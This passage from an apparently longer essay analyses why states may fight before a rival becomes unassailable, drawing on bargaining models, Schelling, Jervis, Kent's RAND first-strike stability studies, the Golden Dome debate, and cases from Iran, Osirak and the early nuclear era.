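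Powell replies that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. If each general would win a civil war half the time, a coin toss gives both the same chance without the destruction. He compares this with binding arbitration, which both parties to a lawsuit may prefer to a trial if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The general who loses the toss may still start the war, so indivisibility is another commitment problem.

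An approaching freeze makes the generals' problem worse. If they toss the coin before the freeze, the loser is left with nothing and can still fight for something worth 20 to him. If they agree to toss it afterward, whoever occupies the palace when the defenses arrive can ignore the result. Taking turns fails in the same way, because nobody can make the first president leave unless the defenses protect the constitution from him.

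Handing over land creates a different problem, because it can strengthen the recipient while the window is still open. Suppose that each tenth of the prize Upland hands over raises Lowland's chance of winning by 0.05. Lowland will then want a share of 0.5 instead of 0.4, because its chance of winning will be 0.6 once it holds 0.5. If each tenth raised its chance by 0.1, Lowland would not be satisfied until it held 0.9 of the prize, and Upland would do better to fight at the start.

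Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which concessions lead to further concessions like this without causing a war. The stronger party takes territory in slices small enough that its rival prefers giving them up to fighting. Peace holds as long as strength changes smoothly with territory, but it can break down if one slice contains a mountain pass that suddenly makes its owner much stronger. When the state giving up the land has all the bargaining power, Powell finds that peace breaks down only if the jump in the chance of winning is at least d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 in the example. When the state taking the land can dictate terms, a jump of any size can be enough if the parties are patient.

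Upland could avoid strengthening Lowland too early by waiting until just before the freeze to hand over the land. But if nobody knows when the freeze will come, each year of waiting brings some chance that the defenses arrive before the handover and Upland keeps everything. Lowland has good reason to suspect that Upland is hoping for this.

### Parties outside the deal

Agreements between two states also affect others. Chadefaux describes a state with a neighbor on each side, one of which is declining. If the middle state gives up strength to reassure the declining neighbor, it also becomes weaker against the other one. If that loss is large enough, the middle state can be better off fighting the declining neighbor, and having more neighbors makes the problem worse. His model is deliberately simple and leaves out alliances, which might protect the middle state. Still, if Upland reduced its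 fortifications to satisfy Lowland, it would also be more exposed to anyone else who could reach the same border.

The parties may also settle at the expense of an absent party. Chadefaux describes how Russia's victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, which feared for the balance of power and might have gone to war. The partition of Poland in 1772 restored the balance by compensating Austria with Polish territory. Chadefaux presents this as a successful negotiation over power, which it was for the partitioning powers. A similar bargain before a freeze would be more attractive to the strong and much worse for the victim, because no later war could reverse it.

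The people who negotiate for a state may gain from a war that would harm it. Powell models a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a settlement. Suppose the faction in office keeps 90 percent of the state's resources and leaves 10 percent to its opponents, and a settlement gives the current rulers an even chance of staying in office. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.2, no division of the prize will satisfy both these rulers and the other state if victory would raise the rulers' chance of staying in office above about 81 percent. The opponents could promise the rulers a generous share after a settlement, but would have no reason to keep the promise once in power.

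Leaders who want a settlement may put themselves at risk by agreeing to one. In 1930 Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi's government signed the London naval agreement, which many right-wing politicians and army officers regarded as treason. Someone tried to assassinate Hamaguchi the same year. Chadefaux adds that a new leader may abandon a schedule of reductions that a predecessor accepted. This is a bigger problem for a promise to keep defenses weak, which every later government would have to honor, than for land transferred before a two-sided freeze.

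### Disagreement about the odds and the date

The calculations so far assume that the parties agree about the odds. If Upland and Lowland each believe that they would win 65 percent of the time, each will insist on at least 0.55 of the prize, and no division gives both of them that much. Under a freeze, no deal is possible if the two estimates add up to more than 1.2. Without a freeze, both sides could be certain of victory and still prefer to settle, because the prize would not be worth a war. A disagreement about the odds that would otherwise be harmless can therefore lead to war when the parties expect a freeze.

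Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war would go, so any disagreement must come from something one knows and the other does not. They could share what they know, but a government can get a better offer by exaggerating its strength. He accepts that leaders may also disagree because they are biased or because war is too complicated to predict, though he does not count these as rationalist explanations. Honest disagreement seems especially likely over a technology that has never been used in battle.

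Better information does not always help the parties settle. Powell argues that Britain tried to satisfy Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he saw no way to accommodate him.

The parties may also disagree about whether a freeze is coming, or when. Suppose that Lowland expects one next year and Upland expects none. Upland thinks Lowland would gain 0.9 and lose 5 by attacking, so it will take any demand for land as a bluff. It would give up a tenth of the prize if it knew that Lowland was serious. But Lowland cannot prove this by saying that it expects a freeze, because a government that expected none could say the same thing to get the land. Moving troops to the border would be more convincing, but Upland might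 take it for the start of an invasion.

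## How fear of a rival's move spreads the race

Two governments whose shares match their strength have no reason to attack each other, even under a freeze. They may still fight if each fears that the other will attack first, so a race can draw in people who want no more than they already have.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading theorist of nuclear strategy, wrote the classic study of this fear, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). It begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could make an attack more likely even between two rational players who understood the predicament.

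### Two contented rivals

Suppose Upland and Lowland each hold half of the prize, and each would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. If both move at once, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one moves, it wins with probability 0.55. The table shows one side's expected payoff as a share of the prize, first with these numbers and then with a first mover that wins with probability 0.59.

| First mover's chance of winning | Both wait | Only this side moves | Only the rival moves | Both move |
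|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

At 0.55, Upland loses 0.05 if it moves when Lowland would have waited (0.45 instead of 0.50) and 0.05 if it waits when Lowland moves (0.35 instead of 0.40). Because these losses are equal, Upland should hold back as long as it thinks Lowland is less than 50 percent likely to move. At 0.59, Upland loses only 0.01 by moving needlessly but 0.09 by waiting when Lowland moves, so it should hold back only if it thinks Lowland is less than 10 percent likely to move.

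If a is the amount by which moving first raises the chance of winning above one half, and c is the cost of fighting as a share of the prize, the highest chance of attack that a contented actor should tolerate is

1 − a/c

The tolerance reaches zero at 0.6. Above that, each side does better by moving whatever the other does, so both move and end up with 0.4, when they could have kept 0.5 by waiting.

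Without a freeze, the prize is worth only 4.6, and Upland's tolerance would be 95 percent in the first case and 92 percent in the second. It would need to be almost certain of an attack before it moved. The freeze makes small doubts dangerous because it makes the losses from war small compared with what the winner keeps.

Handing over part of the prize doesn't help much here, since neither side is demanding more. At 0.55, any division that gives each side at least 0.45 leaves both better off waiting than moving alone. At 0.59, each side needs at least 0.49, and above 0.6 no division can satisfy both. Fearon counts this as another commitment problem, since neither government can rely on the other's promise not to strike first.

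### How a small doubt grows

Upland may have reason to attack partly because Lowland might be afraid of it. Suppose the first mover wins with probability 0.59, and Upland thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Lowland wants everything and will attack regardless. That is below the 10 percent limit above which Upland should attack first. But Upland knows that Lowland has doubts about it too, and thinks that even a content Lowland has a 10 percent chance of being frightened enough to attack. The total chance of an attack is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 percent, so Upland should attack even though it thinks Lowland will very probably leave it alone.

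If Lowland can follow this reasoning, it knows that Upland will attack whether or not Upland is greedy, and its best reply is to attack too. So in this example, fear raises the risk of war suddenly rather than gradually. Neither side attacks while both sides' doubts stay below their limits, but both attack once either side's doubts pass its limit. At 0.55, the same 14.5 percent would not lead to an attack.

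Doubts also add up when several rivals want the same office. An official who thinks each of four colleagues is 5 percent likely to seize power, independently of the others, should see an 18.5 percent chance that at least one of them will. He might trust each of them and still decide to move first.

These numbers depend on a first-mover advantage, which many contests lack. If attacking first gained nothing, *a* would be zero, and Upland would have no reason to attack first even if it were certain of being attacked. Fortifications tend to reduce the advantage. Surprise increases it, as do weapons that a rival can destroy before they are used.

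### Why strong defenses ought to calm everyone

The best reason to doubt that a coming freeze would start a race is a result that the political scientist Robert Jervis published in 1978. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he asked why states that are satisfied with what they have still struggle to reach goals they share. His answer was the security dilemma, in which states with no government above them alarm one another by arming for their own safety. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article on Jervis's work, describes how this can set off a spiral of competition between states that only want security.

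Jervis borrowed Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to catch a rabbit. Upland and Lowland are in the same position when the first mover's chance is below 0.6. Both do best if both wait, but waiting is a mistake if the other side moves. Jervis found cooperation more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others gains little, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, mutual conflict does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate.

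Jervis then asked what military conditions produce such payoffs, and settled on whether defense has the advantage over offense and whether states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. The most dangerous case is when offense has the advantage and the two postures look the same, because a state that only wants safety has to arm like an aggressor. When defense has the advantage, a state can make itself safe without threatening anyone. If that advantage is large enough and the states are of similar size, Jervis thought, aggression becomes nearly impossible and the lack of a world government hardly matters.

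The strongest objection to the race argument is that, if defensive technology calms rivalry, progress toward a freeze should make contented states feel safer each year.

The reply is that Jervis, like Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, compared settled conditions, and the calm he described belongs to the world after the freeze. The formula for Upland's tolerance shows what can happen during the window. Since c is the loss from fighting, L, divided by the value of the prize, V, the tolerance can also be written as

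1 − aV/L

A defensive advantage makes Upland more patient by lowering a and raising L, the loss from fighting. The prospect of a freeze makes Upland less patient by raising V. V can rise as soon as the news arrives, while a and L change only when somebody builds something. In the example, V rises from 4.6 to 50 as the freeze comes close. To keep Upland's tolerance at 95 percent, L would have to grow from 5 to about 54 over the same period.

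Jervis still has a good case if defenses are useful before they are complete. Suppose half-built fortifications raise the loss from fighting from 5 to 20. With a first-mover chance of 0.55, Upland's tolerance is then 87.5 percent even with the freeze about to begin, so it has little to worry about. The objection therefore holds for defenses that improve steadily and protect a little from the start. It fails for defenses that do nothing until a certain date, and it is weaker still for defenses that are dangerous when half-built. A shield against nuclear missiles is the best-studied example of a defense that can be dangerous in this way.

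### Halfway to a missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative followed. Its supporters argued that defenses would make the nuclear balance more stable. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, thought such blanket statements were wrong and set out to test them with colleagues at the research organization RAND. He described the work in his 2008 RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*.

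Kent argued that leaders in a crisis would compare the cost of striking first with the cost of waiting and perhaps having to strike second. He was unhappy with the usual account of deterrence, which compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by doing nothing. Both governments would weigh striking first against waiting, and each would know that the other was doing so. Kent quotes Schelling's phrase for the danger, "the fear of being a poor second for not going first."

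Kent wanted to measure what he called *first-strike stability*, the degree to which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. It depends only on the two sides' forces and how they deploy them. Stress, bad information and misjudgment can also turn a crisis into a war, but he did not think anyone could quantify them.

The stability index scores how bad a nuclear war would be for each side by adding the share of its own society that the war destroys to 0.3 times the share of the enemy's society that survives. Kent chose the weight of 0.3 himself. The index divides each side's score if it strikes first by its score if it strikes second, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first, and an index near 0 means that at least one side could escape almost unharmed by striking first.

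Suppose each side would lose 80 percent of its society if it struck second and 70 percent if it struck first. The cost of striking first is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the cost of striking second is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.89. The ratio of the two is 0.85, and the index is that ratio squared, or 0.73. If a side that struck first would lose only 40 percent, the index would drop to 0.22.

*Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (Kent and DeValk, 1986) studies the shift from offense to defense. It measures a shield by its "defense potential", the number of missile warheads it could stop in an attack. A country has *assured survival* if its shield can stop every missile warhead its rival owns, and *conditional survival* if its shield can stop only the warheads the rival would have left after the country struck first.

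Kent's memoir describes an illustrative case in which the United States and the Soviet Union each have a shield that could stop 3,800 warheads. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, with 3,000 on submarines at sea and 2,000 in 1,000 silos. The Soviet Union has 7,000, with 1,000 at sea and the rest in silos. Some of each side's warheads are accurate enough to destroy silos.

| | United States strikes first | Soviet Union strikes first |
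|---|---|---|
| Silo-destroying warheads launched | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Those that get past the victim's shield | 0 | 1,200 |
| Victim's surviving silo warheads | 6,000 | 800 |
| Victim's submarine warheads | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Size of the retaliation | 7,000 | 3,800 |
| Retaliating warheads that get through | 3,200 | 0 |

The Soviets aim five warheads at each silo. Each warhead has a 24 percent chance of getting through and, if it does, a 70 percent chance of destroying the silo, so about 40 percent of the silos survive. That leaves 800 American warheads for retaliation, exactly as many as the Soviet shield can handle.

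The two shields are equal, but the Soviet Union could come through a missile war unharmed only if it struck first. If it waited and the Americans launched all 5,000 warheads, 1,200 would get through. The United States would suffer heavily whatever it did. American leaders would understand the Soviet temptation to strike first, and would have to wonder whether their rivals could resist it.

The danger comes from the gap between the 3,800 warheads of an American retaliation and the 5,000 of an American first strike. A Soviet shield between those sizes protects only an attacker. The two conditions that Kent and DeValk set for a stable passage both narrow this gap:

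- *Retaliatory forces must survive attack.* If all 5,000 American warheads were at sea, a Soviet first strike would destroy none of them. Any shield that could stop the retaliation could also stop a first strike, so the Soviet Union would have no reason to hurry.
- *The defenses must survive attack as well.* If the Soviets could disable the American shield first, all 5,000 silo-destroying warheads would get through, and almost no silos would be left. A Soviet shield able to stop just 3,000 warheads would then be enough to protect an attacker.

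Kent and DeValk concluded that with highly survivable defenses the United States could reach assured survival without passing through a period in which either side had a great incentive to strike first. This would be less likely if the defenses were vulnerable, or if both powers kept adding silo-destroying weapons without protecting their own forces. Even with the right forces, Kent recalled, the arsenals of the 1980s meant that the United States would have had to build its defenses at nearly twice the Soviet rate to avoid the larger Soviet danger zone.

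Some supporters of missile defense had drawn a similar lesson. The Heritage Foundation's *Managing the Transition from Nuclear Offense to Strategic Defense* proposed moving to defense dominance in stages over decades and protecting retaliatory forces first.

Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the stability index to the same question. They found that the existing balance was robust and that nationwide missile defenses on either side would generally make it less stable. A small shield might handle an accidental launch or a third country's missiles without reducing stability, but the first phase of the planned American deployment seemed to exceed that level. They also thought effective bombers on both sides were critical to any attempt to reach defense dominance, because bombers could still retaliate despite a missile shield.

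According to the RAND memoir, a map of the results for forces of about 1989 has a "sinkhole" in the middle. The index was high when neither side had a shield and when both had very strong ones. It was lowest when the American shield could stop 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet one 2,000 to 5,000. When Kent took a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative through this analysis, the official pointed near the middle of the sinkhole and said, "This is where we want to be."

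Kent also concluded that putting submarines to sea and bombers on alert in a crisis would make war less likely, because forces that an enemy cannot destroy give neither side a reason to rush to strike. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons alone did little for stability and might reduce it. The types of weapons, and how each side based them, mattered more.

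The index measures the temptation to preempt at each point on the map but not the temptation to prevent the next step, which matters for the race argument. For example, the index is high when only one side has a strong shield, because the unprotected side would suffer terribly whether it struck first or second. Kent counts this as robust first-strike stability. But the unprotected side could see that condition coming years ahead, and Powell's formula suggests that it would have the most reason to fight before it arrived. Even a path that avoided the sinkhole entirely could pass through a period in which one side thought it had to act soon or never.

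### Shields that work too well

Kent and his colleagues worried about the transition to strong defenses but treated a world in which both superpowers had them as safe. The political scientist Charles Glaser also doubted that such a world would be safe. In *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, Glaser (1984) assumed for the sake of argument that highly effective defenses were possible and asked whether two well-protected superpowers would be safer than two vulnerable ones.

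He thought nearly perfect shields on both sides might not make them safer, for two main reasons. First, an improvement in one side's weapons changes very little when each side has thousands of warheads that would survive an attack, but if both have nearly perfect shields, even a modest ability to get through the other's gives one side an enormous advantage. Each side would therefore have to keep looking for ways through the other's shield, and would fear that the other was doing the same. Second, neither side would fear nuclear destruction, so starting a conventional war would be less frightening.

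Glaser's objection casts doubt on the premise that the freeze would last. A nuclear balance resting on two perfect shields would hold only until somebody found a way through, so a state that raced to win a good position before the shields were ready might not keep it for long. It would probably also have to keep competing afterward, with more at stake in each breakthrough than before. Leaders who believed this should be less inclined to race, but leaders who invest in a shield are unlikely to believe that somebody will soon get through it.

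### Golden Dome

The question has returned because of Golden Dome, the American program to defend the homeland against missiles, partly with space-based interceptors. When President Trump announced its design in May 2025, he said the system would be fully operational before his term ends in January 2029. That would give Russia and China less than four years to respond, whereas the studies of the 1980s had assumed the transition would take many years.

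Russia and China have objected strongly to the US Golden Dome program. *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), a discussion among three specialists at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes a joint statement in which the two countries call the program "deeply destabilizing" and accuse the United States of refusing to recognize that offensive and defensive strategic weapons are inseparable. At the United Nations, China accused the United States of turning outer space into a domain of war. Heather Williams, one of the specialists, reported research by two colleagues who found that Moscow and Beijing present the program as a bid for supremacy while also questioning whether the United States can build it.

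Those two positions are largely compatible, because a shield that could not stop a full attack might still stop the warheads left after an American first strike. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, an American attack would destroy 400 of them, and the shield can stop 200. If the country launched first, 400 warheads would get through, but if it waited and the Americans attacked, none would. Anything that helped an attacker find and destroy more missiles, as advanced AI might, would make a smaller shield sufficient. American policy long accepted this reasoning. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), which criticizes that policy, describes how the United States deliberately left its homeland vulnerable to Russia and China, for fear that protecting it would lead them to build more weapons or strike first in a crisis.

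Defenders of the program reject this reasoning. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls the idea that missile defenses are destabilizing a dated Cold War notion. Peters (2026) makes the fullest recent case in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation. He argues that without a shield, an enemy could fire a handful of missiles at American targets and hope for a limited response or a negotiated settlement. A shield would force it to fire dozens or hundreds, which would almost certainly bring a devastating reply, so it would probably not fire at all. He adds that Russia and China together could achieve a first-strike superiority over the United States that neither has alone.

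Peters also denies that a protected country would be tempted to attack. He writes that the United States could have carried out a successful first strike on the Soviet Union during the first fifteen years of the Cold War but did not. Nor did it attack China in the early 1960s, when China was clearly seeking nuclear weapons.

This restraint is evidence of how the stronger side behaved, but a race spreads through the fear of the weaker side, which has to judge intentions it cannot see. Peters claims that defenses fit the definition of stability perfectly because they make an enemy's strike less effective. In the example with 600 warheads, though, the shield stops a third of the enemy's first strike and all of its retaliation, so it weakens the enemy more if the enemy waits than if it attacks first. Peters also acknowledges that a country with both a secure retaliatory force and first-strike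 superiority may look highly threatening to weaker rivals.

The RAND work partly supports his side on a different point. A country with no shield gains little by striking first, because it will suffer terribly either way. China or Russia would therefore be more likely to respond to Golden Dome by building missiles than by launching them. Peters doubts that they would do even that, since money spent on defeating the shield is money they cannot spend on taking Taiwan or rebuilding an army after Ukraine. Williams notes that both have been expanding their arsenals for at least a decade anyway, and puts the growth of China's at 20 percent a year. It would be more worrying if they also built national shields, because two partial shields would take everyone back toward Kent's sinkhole. Peters points out that they are already building missile defense networks.

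Much depends on how large Golden Dome will be. Tom Karako, who directs the CSIS missile defense project, expects it to be stabilizing and says a perfect defense is not possible. He predicts a system much more limited in the number of threats it can stop and the area it protects. If he is right, the United States will not become unassailable, and the program might stay below the level at which Kent and Thaler expected trouble. That level would be lower against China than it was against the Soviet Union, whose missiles carried thousands of warheads.

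When asked in November 2025 whether Golden Dome would be destabilizing, Williams said she did not know because she still did not know what it was. She and Karako both wanted the government to release more information. Russian and Chinese planners faced the same uncertainty, and planners who cannot tell how well a missile shield will work have reason to prepare for an effective one.

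## What states have done when a rival was about to become unassailable

Several times since 1945, governments have watched a rival build something that might put it beyond reach, as Russia and China are doing now. Some said openly that they faced a deadline, and the actions taken in these cases can be compared with what the attack condition would predict. Most of the cases involve nuclear weapons, because few governments will attack a country that can answer with a nuclear strike. The chance to attack therefore largely ends with a rival's first bomb, which its enemies can often see coming.

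Iran is the most useful case because its enemies announced much the same deadline in 2011 and 2026. No country attacked Iran the first time, but two did the second time.

### Israel's deadline in 2012

In September 2009 President Obama disclosed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. In November 2011 the Israeli defense minister, Ehud Barak, began warning that in "probably three-quarters" of a year Iran's program would enter a "zone of immunity", where an Israeli attack could no longer do it serious harm.

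*Restraining an Ally*, a study of the episode that draws on interviews with Israeli and American officials, describes how seriously Washington took this. In 2011 Israel's army and its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, received orders to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. Israel refused to promise the United States early warning and called off a joint exercise. In February 2012 the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke of a "strong likelihood" that Israel would strike before June.

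Israel never carried out the strike, partly because only Israel was about to lose the ability to attack. The United States had bombs that could penetrate Fordow and aircraft to carry them, so it could still attack long after Israel could not. Panetta told Barak that Israel could give the Iranians "a black eye" while the United States could deliver the "knockout punch". If Israel waited until it could no longer attack, it would still have a powerful ally with the same goal.

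Barak doubted that a promise of later American action was worth much. He told Obama in 2012 that "there are no future contracts in statesmanship", meaning that no leader can bind himself to what he will do in a year or two. He considered stopping Iran a vital interest for Israel but only an important one for the United States. The allies had a commitment problem. Both wanted Israel to wait and the United States to act later if necessary, but Obama could not prove that he would act.

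The American government tried to make it easier for Israel to wait and harder for it to attack. It sent senior officials to Israel about every two weeks, partly because, as the White House adviser Gary Samore recalled, Israel could hardly attack while the vice president was on his way. General Martin Dempsey, the highest-ranking American military officer, said he did not want to be "complicit" in an attack. An Israeli newspaper, citing sources in the United States, reported that Israel's own military and security chiefs unanimously opposed attacking.

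Washington also made concessions. It imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and oil exports. Together with a European embargo, these cut Iran's crude exports by 60 percent. William Burns, then deputy secretary of state, thought the sanctions might otherwise have taken another year or so. Obama said publicly that he was not bluffing about military force, but he refused to say at what point he would use it.

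Israel may never have intended to attack. Barak and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, kept their plans from nearly everyone, including ministers. Netanyahu's national security adviser believed they were serious, while the director of the Mossad had doubts all along and later suggested that the order to prepare might have been a signal to Washington. According to *Restraining an Ally*, Israel deliberately created a war scare to gain bargaining power over the United States. On that reading, the deadline made the threat believable enough that the United States, rather than Israel's rival, made concessions to prevent an attack.

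The scare ended in September 2012. Barak privately let Obama know that he no longer favored a strike, and Netanyahu told the United Nations that the critical stage would come the next spring or summer. As the deadline approached, it had been pushed back by more than half a year. By the following summer the United States and Iran were well into talks that led to a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's program. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

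The United States did keep its ability to strike for much longer. Its bombers hit Fordow in June 2025, nearly thirteen years after Barak had expected the program to be out of Israel's reach. But the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) cites reporting that General Dan Caine, who by then held Dempsey's old post, told Congress that the underground storage at Esfahan was too deep for the largest American bunker-busting bomb. The United States hit the tunnel entrances instead. Most of Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, was probably stored there.

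### The attack of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time the deadline concerned conventional weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was building a "conventional shield" of missiles, drones and ships, large enough to deter anyone from attacking its nuclear program. In remarks to reporters on March 3, broadcast by CNN (2026), he said the attack would take away Iran's ability to "hide behind a zone of immunity", which was Barak's phrase. He told a House committee in June that Iran had wanted to be able to say that the consequences of attacking it "makes us untouchable, makes us immune", according to Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Discusses Admin's Efforts to Prevent a Nuclear Iran with Secretary Rubio* (2026).

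This shield consisted mostly of offensive weapons, which would protect Iran by increasing the harm an attacker would suffer instead of making an attack less likely to succeed. The attack condition applies in much the same way to both kinds of protection, since either can make an attack not worth launching.

Rubio also said that Iran could reach the point of immunity within 12 to 18 months, and that it was producing more than 100 short-range missiles a month, faster than its opponents could produce interceptors (*Marco Rubio on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Netanyahu gave a shorter estimate, telling Fox News that new underground bunkers would have made Iran's missile and nuclear programs "immune within months". He then stated the race argument clearly, saying, "If no action was taken now, no action could be taken in the future."

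But the same officials gave other reasons. On March 2 Rubio said that the United States knew Israel was going to strike and Iran would then attack American forces, and that the United States would have suffered "higher casualties" had it waited, according to AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026). He called this an imminent threat. In Levy's terms, such a threat is a reason for a preemptive attack, while the shield is a reason for a preventive one. The next day Rubio reconciled the two reasons by saying that President Trump had already decided to destroy Iran's missiles and that Israel's plan affected only the timing. Trump had said that Iran was trying to rebuild its nuclear program and that its missiles could soon reach the United States.

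Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, counted four official reasons for the war in about a week, citing the nuclear program, the missiles, the navy and regime change. He said in a *PBS NewsHour* interview, published by Nawaz and Anderson, that classified briefings had given him no evidence of an imminent threat. A Senate resolution to stop the war unless Congress authorized it failed with 47 votes in favor.

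Lawyers objected to Rubio's argument about Israel's plan. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) imagines that Isabella is about to attack Ira, who has said he will shoot Usa if Isabella attacks. Usa might have a case for disarming Ira first if she has nothing to do with Isabella's plan. If she is helping Isabella, she has to stop before she can claim self-defense. The United States and Israel had planned their attack together for months, so on this view Rubio's argument fails.

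The Arms Control Association disputed the facts behind the other reasons. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, said he saw no structured Iranian program to make nuclear weapons. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week and probably built warheads within six months, but by February 2026 it would have needed longer. American military intelligence had estimated that Iran might need until 2035 or later to build a missile force that could reach the United States. The association also warned against treating possession of ballistic missiles alone as an imminent threat.

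Warner made the objection that matters most for the race argument when he said that Iran "was not going to be stronger a month from now" and asked why the United States had not let negotiations continue. The two governments met in Geneva on February 26, and technical talks were due the following week. Iran had reportedly offered to stop enriching uranium for several years, and the Omani mediator said a deal was within reach. Rubio himself estimated that the window would stay open for at least a year, so waiting a few weeks carried little risk of missing it.

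Each month of waiting would have let Iran build more missiles and made the war somewhat more destructive. Another 100 missiles would be about a fifth of the number Iran fired at Israel in June 2025. Anyone who thought the talks had a fair chance would have seen that as a small added danger and worth accepting. Rubio said that Trump had concluded Iran was playing for time, and someone who believes that has no reason to accept even a small added danger. The shield may explain why Trump wanted a war with Iran at some point, but it does not explain why he started one two days after a round of talks.

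It is also hard to tell how much the shield influenced the decision. A government that has to justify a war has a strong incentive to say that time was running out. The public statements show that the administration expected the argument to persuade people, but they are weaker evidence that it persuaded Trump.

The war did not end concern about Iran's nuclear program. Rubio told the House committee in June that Iran's navy had been sunk, and that its defense industry had lost 80 to 90 percent of its capacity and would take years to rebuild. But in November, Western officials said that a significant part of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near its main enrichment complex. One of them thought Iran now had every incentive to build a secret nuclear program as protection against another attack, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington,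 Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026).

These officials spoke anonymously, and nobody outside Iran can check where the uranium is. The same article reported that Trump had held off further bombing partly because Iran might retaliate against energy infrastructure in the Gulf. If so, Iran still had some of the immunity that the war was meant to prevent. There was still no deal on November 20, and JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) relayed a CBS report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive.

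### Osirak

Israel had acted on a similar deadline in 1981. France was building Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad, and Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. On June 7 Israeli aircraft destroyed it. The government explained that the reactor would start operating in July or September, and that bombing it afterward would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft could have reached the building just as easily in October, but an attack then would have harmed many more people.

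Prime Minister Menachem Begin had a second deadline, the June 30 election, because he feared that a victorious opponent would not order the attack. Leaders can therefore think they must act now because they expect to lose power, even when their country could safely wait.

Israel could not expect an ally to destroy the reactor later, and a raid on a single building required few resources. Both conditions held again in 2007, when Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, but neither held in 2012.

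The raid on Osirak delayed Iraq's progress toward a bomb but may also have made Iraq more determined to build one. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the raid set off a new covert weapons program, while forcing Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid created some of the danger that Israel wanted to prevent, and the attacks on Iran may have done the same.

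### Windows that closed quietly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. Officials in Washington expected the monopoly to end, and some people wanted to use it while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy, but the US government never seriously tried to exploit the monopoly.

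American leaders had moral objections to a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, but they also doubted that it would work. The United States had about 13 atomic bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later. NSC-68, a 1950 review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. The review concluded that atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant.

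The Americans also misjudged the date. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought a first Soviet bomb most likely in the middle of 1953, and the test came eight weeks later. Anyone who had planned to decide in 1951 or 1952 would have found that the Soviet Union already had the bomb. The Soviet Union still needed many more bombs, and aircraft or missiles that could deliver them to the United States, before it would be unassailable. Peters's observation that the United States passed up a first strike for about fifteen years fits a window that closed slowly.

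The Kennedy and Johnson administrations both considered stopping China from getting the bomb, but neither did. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the administrations' discussions from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether he would join in action against the Chinese program or tolerate it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

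In 1964 a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, because the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger. It added that the government probably did not know where all the important sites were, and that bombing the known ones would only delay the program. In September President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. The test followed on October 16. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used uranium, which suggests that the doubts about American intelligence were justified.

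The advisers were right that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb. It would protect China, but nothing the United States wanted depended on being able to invade. Within eight years of China's first nuclear test, an American president was visiting Beijing. The advisers had questioned whether the deadline mattered, which is easy to forget to do when time to act seems to be running out.

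### How often states attack

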